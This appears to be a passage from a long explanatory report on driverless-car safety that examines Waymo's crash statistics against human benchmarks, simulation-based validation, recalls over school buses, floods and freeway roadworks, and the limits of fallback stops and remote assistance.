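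Engineers couldn't safely multiply the failure rates of the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because those programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A perfect backup handles even the difficult inputs correctly, so this problem doesn't arise. The two estimates can still both be wrong for the same reason, for example if the engineers misunderstood the requirement in a way that affects both systems.

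A proof like seL4's can support a high probability of perfection, but only if the specification and the assumptions about the world are right. The argument is therefore most useful for small programs with few assumptions, such as those that control the level-crossing barrier or a reactor's emergency shutdown.

The argument can't currently apply to a whole self-driving car. Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones show that its software had faults that mattered, and nobody has a good reason to think the latest repairs removed the last one. The argument might apply to a small part of the car, such as a program that rejects any path that leaves too little room to brake, but that program would still rely on other software to detect the vehicle ahead.

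### Driving faster than time in a simulator

Developers can also collect evidence faster by using importance sampling to make dangerous events more common in simulation. Choosing which events is hard, because randomly increasing bad driving would mostly produce crashes from which developers learn little about the car.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a neural network to make these decisions. The method has three steps:

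1. A model based on recordings of real traffic gives the probability of each manoeuvre by the vehicles around the car under test.
2. At a moment when a manoeuvre could lead to a crash, such as cutting in sharply, the network may raise its probability. At other moments the surrounding vehicles drive as they do in the model.
3. Each resulting crash receives a weight equal to the natural probability of the manoeuvres that led to it, divided by their raised probability.

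To overcome the "curse of rarity" in training this network, the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined the dangerous ones together.

The researchers then tested a real automated car on physical highway and urban tracks. The surrounding vehicles existed only in a simulation, which fed their positions to the car's software. This method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. With that speedup, a test equivalent to 275 million miles of ordinary driving would take between 2,750 and 275,000 miles, which a developer could easily complete before release.

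The accuracy of the results depends on the traffic model. If the model has drivers cutting in sharply once in 10,000 opportunities, but real drivers do so once in 2,000, the simulator will give each resulting crash one-fifth of the weight it should have. Running more simulations will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

In *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers on recorded traffic and adjusted their behaviour until crashes and near misses occurred about as often as in reality, and in similar forms. Developers can check a simulator this way if they have good records of the place they are simulating, but such records are less useful for events that appear in them once or not at all.

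Waymo has used simulation to study deaths directly. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But all the crashes in the study were between human drivers, so it couldn't include deaths that only a driverless car would cause, such as those from crashes like Uber's, in which the software kept changing its label for a woman pushing a bicycle.

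Newer simulators can create scenes that no car has recorded. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a system that generates artificial camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Developers can use such scenes to find faults, but a person or a program has to propose each kind of scene. Developers also can't convert the results into a death rate, because they don't know how often an invented scene would occur on real roads.

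A car's death rate is the sum of the rate from situations in the simulator and the rate from everything else. Suppose the developers proved by simulation that the modelled situations cause 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To match the human rate of 1.09, they would still have to show that all other situations together cause no more than 0.99. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 303 million miles on real roads without a death from those other situations.

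## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are enough to show whether its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Before any company had such a record, people often argued that human error causes 94% of crashes, so software that never drinks or falls asleep could prevent nearly all of them.

### The 94% claim

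The figure comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes, which researchers investigated at the scene between July 2005 and December 2007. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) defines this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact, which is often the last failure in a chain. The researchers assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. They did not know the critical reason in the remaining 2%.

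Suppose a driver glances at a phone on a wide, fast road with no crosswalk and hits someone crossing to a bus stop. The critical reason is the driver's inattention, although a crosswalk or a lower speed limit might also have prevented the crash. NHTSA warns against treating the critical reason as the cause of a crash or as a finding of fault. Its researchers inspected only the outside of the vehicles, so they could easily miss a mechanical problem. In Streetsblog USA (2020), Leah Shahum, who directs the road-safety group Vision Zero Network, complained that the "94 percent myth" distracts attention from badly designed roads and high speed limits.

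Replacing human drivers with software would prevent 94% of crashes only if the software avoided every kind of human mistake and added none of its own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, examined the first condition using more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes an imagined future in which every vehicle drives itself, the sensors work perfectly and nothing malfunctions, but the cars take the same risks as people.

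Such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes that came purely from failures of perception, such as distraction or a hazard seen too late, and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver. The other two-thirds might still happen, because they involved things like misjudged gaps, excessive speed and clumsy swerves. Poor planning and decisions, including speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40% of all the crashes.

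The two-thirds figure applies only to cars that drive like people, though it is sometimes treated as a forecast. IIHS's researchers expected developers to do better if they put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive sooner. Only a driving record can show whether any developer has done so.

### Making the two crash rates comparable

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. The rates for a driverless fleet and for human drivers can differ for reasons unrelated to driving skill.

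Differences in where cars drive can make a comparison of their crash rates misleading. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is three. A driverless taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown has four. The fleet's rate is higher than the human average, but lower than the five that people would average on the same mix of streets.

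Waymo corrects for this by weighting the human rate according to how many miles its own cars drive in each part of a city. It also leaves out freeways and includes only passenger vehicles in the human data. It can't make the same correction for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

Crash reporting differs too. Waymo has to tell NHTSA about any crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported count by 0.68. This raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would be 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

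The comparison counts crashes on both sides regardless of fault. If a driver runs into a Waymo waiting at a red light, that counts as a Waymo crash. This makes Waymo's record look worse than a count of the software's own mistakes would, but it also means the company doesn't have to judge its own conduct.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

These are the results that Waymo reports for its five cities:

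| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 at the benchmark rate. Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Even the 95% upper bound on Waymo's figure, 7.75, is 87% below 58.

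The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash. The table shows injury crashes only.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
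| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the remaining crashes, and in most of them the Waymo was probably the car in front. Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million earlier miles for the IIHS. Among two-vehicle crashes serious enough for a police report, they found two in which a Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead and 13 in which another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead at a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

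The rear-end collisions with Uber's test cars were hard to interpret without a human figure for comparison, but there is one for Waymo. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. With only 13 cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the cars attract rear-end collisions.

An 82% reduction is also much larger than the one-third reduction that IIHS expected from cars that perceived better than people but took the same risks. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, so they don't take all of those risks. Intersection crashes nearly disappeared, which suggests that the cars also avoid many collisions that another driver would have caused.

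The results are less clear for some types of crash. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes, against an expected 13, and 19 secondary crashes, against an expected 30. Both differences could be due to chance.

### Evidence from insurers and outside researchers

Waymo's own researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) found no type of crash that was significantly more common with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. According to a summary by the website Human Progress, injury crash rates were 96% lower at intersections, 92% lower for pedestrians and 82% lower for cyclists. The 2026 figures are almost the same or slightly better. Since the cars drove nearly four-fifths of the 271.3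 million miles after that study, the lower crash rates have lasted while the fleet grew and the software changed.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party claims over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Jang (2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. These are 88% and 92% below the human figures. Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims, and the 95% upper bound for two events is 6.3, so the reduction is probably at least 75% despite the small count. Liability claims also come closer to measuring blame, since somebody has to think the car's owner should pay.

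Teoh and colleagues dealt with the reporting problem by filtering the driverless cars' crashes rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They read the companies' reports to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. Of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies, they judged that only 159 might qualify, and 64 of those involved Waymo's cars with no human driver. That gave Waymo a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, which almost exactly matches Waymo's own figure.

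The estimates agree less closely for single cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its largest in any city, while Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76%. For all police-reportable crashes there, Teoh and colleagues' figure is only 35%. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that this lower figure may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to police.

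The human benchmarks for San Francisco differ far more than the results do. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest may be due to geography, because Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers an urban area that includes Oakland. Neither study reconciles the two benchmarks. Still, Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, about half the lower benchmark, even though it includes minor injuries that police might never have recorded.

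Some other results in the IIHS study also rest on very few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, with a margin of error from 62% lower to nearly four times higher. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the large reduction for cyclists in Waymo's figures.

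*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so it doesn't need mileage. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes were similarly underrepresented. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. A comparison of shares can't show that a fleet crashes less often, but the pattern matches the one in Waymo's table.

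### Objections to the comparison

Waymo publishes the figures itself, and critics quoted by Quartz want more independent evaluation. Waymo replies that its crash data comes from federally required reports, that it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data. The outside studies use independent methods, but their data is only partly independent, because they also use these crash reports and Teoh and colleagues had to take the mileage from Waymo.

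Companies do sometimes report badly. Cruise, a competitor that General Motors owned, signed a consent order with NHTSA after failing to report fully on a crash with a pedestrian. The wording of reports is a subtler problem, because an operator's description can evidently influence a reader's view of who hit whom. Jang had an AI model read the companies' descriptions of 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other party. The model's reading matched in only seven.

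However, only a very large error could remove the difference in injury crashes. Waymo's cars would have to have driven only about 48 million miles instead of the reported 271.3 million, or the company would have to have left out about 840 injury crashes. Many of those crashes would have involved other drivers, police officers and insurers, so they would have been hard to hide.

The comparison leaves out freeways, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data were on interstates and freeways. Waymo says its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, which it plans to publish later. The cities also have almost no snow, so an 82% reduction on Phoenix streets is not evidence about freeway driving in winter. The recall over closed construction zones shows that freeways also bring problems of their own.

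Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and add that a car is not necessarily "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than people do.

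If, hypothetically, the worst tenth of driving caused half of all injury crashes, the other nine-tenths would have a rate of 3.77 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.1 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 68% lower. The worst tenth would have to cause about 84% of the crashes for the rest to match Waymo's rate. Bad drivers probably don't account for the whole difference, but these figures aren't enough to establish whether the cars meet a standard like Britain's "careful and competent" driver in every respect.

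Many human-driven cars are older and lack automatic braking and other recent safety features, so Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

Many of Waymo's cars are empty, so a crash can't injure anyone inside them. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a Waymo with no one inside. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. That estimate covers only what happens after a crash has begun. Waymo makes the good point that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that deploy them are also down by 82%.

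Empty cars also add traffic. Waymo says its service could increase the total number of crashes only if it raised overall mileage by more than 80%. This understates its case, because at 18% of the human injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

Remote assistance is harder to separate from the result, because the crash counts can't be used to divide the credit between the software and its human helpers. Waymo says that remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and that an outside audit found it consistent with good industry practice. Whether the software or a remote assistant prevented a crash makes no difference to a passenger, but it matters when judging whether software drives better than people, because the rate of 0.67 is for both together.

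### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Teoh and colleagues mention that the injuries were minor and that the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before hitting the child. Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

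We can work out what this claim requires. Suppose both drivers brake at 8 m/s².

1. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour takes about 3.2 metres.
2. Slowing from 17 to 14 takes about 1.2 metres.
3. The software therefore began to brake about 2 metres earlier, which at 17 miles an hour is about a quarter of a second.

Software plausibly reacts a quarter of a second faster than an attentive driver, and its advantage over a driver looking at a phone would be larger. A pedestrian hit at 6 miles an hour is much less likely to be seriously injured than one hit at 14.

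But the claim assumes that the human driver was also going at 17 miles an hour. If this driver takes one second to start braking, the car travels 7.6 metres in that second and another 1.2 metres under braking before the impact, so the child must have appeared about 8.8 metres ahead. At 12 miles an hour, the same driver would travel 5.4 metres before braking and need 1.8 metres more to stop, which would leave more than a metre and a half between the car and the child.

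Parents were dropping children off at the school, and cars were double-parked along the street. A careful driver might well have slowed to 12 miles an hour there, which doesn't require fast reactions. Many drivers wouldn't have, and some would have been going faster than the Waymo. So the software may have done better than a typical driver and worse than a very careful one. Waymo's comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared. IIHS said in 2020 that self-driving cars would need to go more slowly than people do where there are many pedestrians.

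One collision and a model aren't enough to show how the cars generally behave around children. The seven pedestrian injury crashes, compared with an expected 93, are much better evidence that the cars usually do well around people on foot. However, those figures don't separate children from adults or school streets from other streets.

### Other companies

This evidence about crash rates doesn't necessarily apply to other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other operators in the United States publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to.

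Cruise is the best documented of the other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares early driving in San Francisco, when Waymo had reported about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. In the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that might have merited a police report. Teoh and colleagues thought Cruise's car had been, or might have been, the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

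Zoox, which Amazon owns, reported 53 crashes in the same period, of which ten might have merited a police report. Those ten are almost no evidence about driverless performance, because the crashes identified as driverless in the reports all involved Waymo or Cruise cars. When Jang left Waymo out of the rear-end comparison, the remaining companies' cars still rear-ended others only about 14 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. The margin of error runs from zero to 45, and the result doesn't distinguish between the companies.

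Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period Teoh and colleagues studied, and at first put an employee in each car. The company also publishes crash figures for its Level 2 driver-assistance system, but to compare them with Waymo's record, we would need to know how many crashes the human drivers prevented.

Baidu runs its driverless taxis mainly in Chinese cities, so their crashes don't appear in NHTSA's reports. A fair comparison would need the taxis' mileage and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets, and would have to allow for reporting habits that may differ from American ones.

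A new service would need to drive about two million miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its injury crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers, which Teoh and colleagues put at 1.49 per million miles. Outsiders can't check this unless the company publishes its mileage.

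## How driverless cars cope with situations nobody foresaw

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average over mostly ordinary driving. Its cars also encounter situations that the developers left out of the specification or specified wrongly. Waymo can then repair the software after a failure, keep the cars away from places where the failure might recur, have a car stop when it can't safely continue, or let the car request help from a person. Events on American roads between 2023 and 2026 tested all four defences.

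Few of these events involved anything unusual. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, was already pointing out that roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo had foreseen both situations but not how its software would respond to them, and a year later both had contributed to the cars being banned from freeways in California.

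### Repairing the software after a failure

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and met a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a small hinged stop sign, extended. Drivers normally have to wait until the bus retracts the arm. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped but then steered round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove past the stop arm.

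Waymo's recall report to NHTSA explains how such failures arose. The software already had features to stop a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

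The car had recognised the bus and yielded to it, so more training pictures of buses would not have fixed this fault. Waymo changed the software to prioritise waiting for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Engineers identified the fault in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first event Waymo traced to it. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

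Austin's school district wrote to NHTSA that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. The Robot Report notes that five came after Waymo had assured the district that an update would solve the problem. Those five happened in November, so some of the cars may not have had the update yet. But by late January the count was 23, and the district said that violations had continued after the December recall, as Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those came before August, the fault described in the recall can't explain them.

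The Austin district also tried to help train the cars to stop for its buses. This didn't work, according to the headline of a March 2026 WIRED report that Koopman cites. He says nobody is sure why such retraining fails, but he suspects the cause is using one large network for the whole driving task. If such a network learns to do something wrong, engineers may struggle to work out which training examples would correct it.

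On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether a software fix had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

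Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the query opened 50 weeks afterwards. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 21 in the next 50, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 81%. The repair did not fix the whole problem, but it may have fixed much of it.

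Waymo says its cars have received no citations over school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and the police act on it. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a citation.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. At 3,000 a week, the cars would have had about 60,000 encounters in the roughly 20 weeks since the school year began. Austin's 23 violations alone would then be one failure in every 2,600 encounters. Most riders would never see a failure, but the fleet would illegally pass a school bus about once a week.

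### Keeping the cars out of trouble

A company can also restrict where and in what conditions its cars drive while its engineers work on a repair, as Waymo did after the flood in April 2026. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, one of its cars had detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept driving. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the empty car away.

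In May, Waymo paused all service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April limits were not enough because they depended on predicting where floods were likely and covered only faster roads, so a car could still encounter a flood elsewhere.

Closed freeway lanes were a problem for longer. The earlier events in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, and the later ones from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

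| Date in 2026 | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned roadworks in Phoenix, past signs saying the ramps were closed | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | | Every car received new software, and freeway service began to resume on 25 June |
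| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic in San Francisco | |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes | California banned driverless Waymo cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide |
| 19 November | | Waymo recalled 4,488 cars |

Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars entered construction zones in May: the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, or it had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger who went through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance and that the car sped up.

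The June remedy was supposed to correct both causes and make a car slow down when it might be in roadworks. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the November incidents happened despite these corrections and an earlier restriction, and called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

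If there were no entries between 25 June and 1 October, the three months after the cars returned to freeways, the repair must have looked successful. At the rate of the following 40 days, there would have been about 27 entries in that period. Something had probably changed, such as the software, the roads the cars used or the number of roadworks, so the summer record was a poor guide to the autumn.

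Partial limits also work badly for hazards that come and go. Waymo can mark a planned closure on its maps, which might have prevented the six entries in Phoenix. It can't mark a lane that a crew has just closed after a crash, so the car has to recognise the cones.

*Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains how police carry out an operation like the one on 6 November. A patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which creates a gap in the traffic ahead. There are no cones or signs to recognise. Hogan was confused the first time he saw this, but he stayed behind the patrol car because he thought the officer probably didn't want to be passed. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

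The nationwide suspension is more dependable than the earlier limits, because a driverless car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But Waymo loses its whole freeway service, and the suspension doesn't help with roadworks on city streets.

### Stopping when the car can't continue

A car in an unfamiliar situation can still make a fallback stop. The developers have to decide in advance where it should stop, and their choice depends on assumptions about the world, as does the rest of the specification.

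Cruise's cars could pull over after a collision. This is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, which the software had not established. Cruise later recalled its cars to change how they respond after a crash.

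Waymo's response after hitting the child in Santa Monica was safer. The car stopped in its lane and stayed there. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan phoned the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Koopman says a remote assistant may need to check, for example, what is under the tyres. The live cameras may not show this, so he suggests reviewing what happened before the car asked for help.

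A stop that is safe for one car can be harmful when hundreds of cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and held up traffic across the city. Koopman told her that a robotaxi should at least be able to handle one dead traffic light, and that a company also needs a plan for when all the lights go out. Even if 98% of 1,000 cars respond correctly, 20 are left stopped in the streets, possibly during an earthquake.

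He recommends a full rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercises that American airports must hold every three years. Before a real emergency happens, a rehearsal can expose false assumptions that a simulation might share, such as a wrong telephone number for a hospital.

### Asking a person

A remote assistant can look at a dead traffic light through the car's cameras and tell the car when to go. This works only if an assistant is free. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 assistants, and each question takes a minute. If more than 20 cars need help at once, some will have to wait.

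1. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours. The assistants receive about eight questions a minute and can answer 20, so there is little waiting.
2. In a power cut each car meets a dead light after two minutes of driving and asks again. The assistants can still answer only 20 questions a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once in 50 minutes.
3. A car therefore drives for two minutes, spends one minute getting help and waits for the other 47.

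These figures are invented, but any company that hires only enough assistants for a normal day will have the same problem. Koopman warns companies to plan for such a surge.

A remote assistant who is available to answer can still be wrong. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings, reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No," and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so at least on this occasion human drivers did no better.

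Koopman lists four conditions for remote help to be safe:

- The car has to know when to ask.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve it.
- The company has to keep the assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often can't detect them.

In Austin the car did ask, and it had stopped, so there was time to answer. But the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car acted on that answer. The investigators have not yet said why the assistant made the mistake. Companies say their software can reject bad advice, but Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, remarks that it apparently didn't do so for school buses.

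The software could compare the assistant's answer with its own evidence. Suppose a car asks whether the signals are active on each of 1,000 buses. Its sensors indicate a 90% chance each time that they are, and assistants give the wrong answer once in 100 times. The signals are active on 900 of the buses, and assistants wrongly answer "no" for nine of these. They correctly answer "no" for 99 of the other 100. The car therefore hears "no" 108 times, and it would be wrong to proceed on nine of them, or about 8%. That is far too risky when the car can wait until the bus moves off.

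If the car also sent its question to a second assistant before passing, the risk would fall below 0.1%, provided the two assistants made their mistakes independently. But they might make the same mistake if both were looking at the same blurred image. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes even though they worked separately.

### Knowing when to ask

Koopman considers the first of his conditions a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be overconfident about situations missing from its training. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a program has to decide whether a road is dry or wet from one sensor reading, x. In its training examples, dry roads gave readings near 0 and wet roads gave readings near 1. Training might produce this formula:

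probability that the road is wet = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

| Road | Reading | Calculated probability of "wet" |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 0.7% |
| Damp | 0.5 | 50% |
| Wet | 1 | 99.3% |
| Flooded | 3 | More than 99.99999% |

The training examples included neither the damp road nor the flooded one. For the damp road, the probability of 50% is a useful warning that the car should slow down or ask for help. For the flooded road, the result is almost certain, more so than for the wet roads the program learned from. This happens because the formula measures how far a reading is from the boundary between dry and wet, not how far it is from the training examples.

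Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar situations. One option is to compare each new reading with the training examples and raise an alarm if none is close. The flood's reading of 3 would trigger this alarm because the nearest examples are around 1. Another is to train several networks separately and treat differences between their outputs as a sign of trouble, although networks trained on the same examples may all give the same wrong answer. A third is to check the software's predictions against what happens next. A patrol car weaving across a freeway would keep contradicting the prediction that it will stay in its lane.

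These checks are much harder to use with cameras than with a single reading. Every image differs from the training images in some way, and most of the differences don't matter. An unusual shadow may change more of the image than a child's foot behind a parked van. An alarm that is too sensitive will therefore often go off needlessly. If a check runs once a second and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 times, each car will have 3.6 false alarms an hour, and a fleet of 4,000 cars will send its assistants 14,400 needless requests an hour. Engineers could make the alarm less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the situations it was meant to catch.

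Some situations are new only because they combine ordinary things in an unusual way, such as a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In others, something important has gone out of view. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the second recall of November 2026 followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

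*NHTSA SGO crash report* describes what is probably the same crash, in Austin. The other driver had entered the intersection on an officer's instructions. The Waymo was travelling at 8 miles an hour, and nobody reported an injury, but both cars had to be towed. Waymo wrote that its car stopped and then proceeded "after cross traffic cleared", but did not mention any signal to stop. It recorded the location as within the car's operating domain.

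An alarm for unfamiliar scenes might not have gone off when the car moved off, because the car was at a clear intersection, one of the most common sights in driving. The software needed to keep a record that an officer had told the car to wait and had not yet told it to go. Uber's software had a similar weakness, because it discarded the earlier positions of the woman in Tempe each time it reclassified her.

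Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. Software that remembers an officer's signal must also decide when the signal has expired. The officer may wave the car on while a lorry is in the way, hand over to a colleague, or leave once the traffic lights are working again. If the car keeps following the instruction for too long, it will block traffic.

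### Whose reliability the record measures

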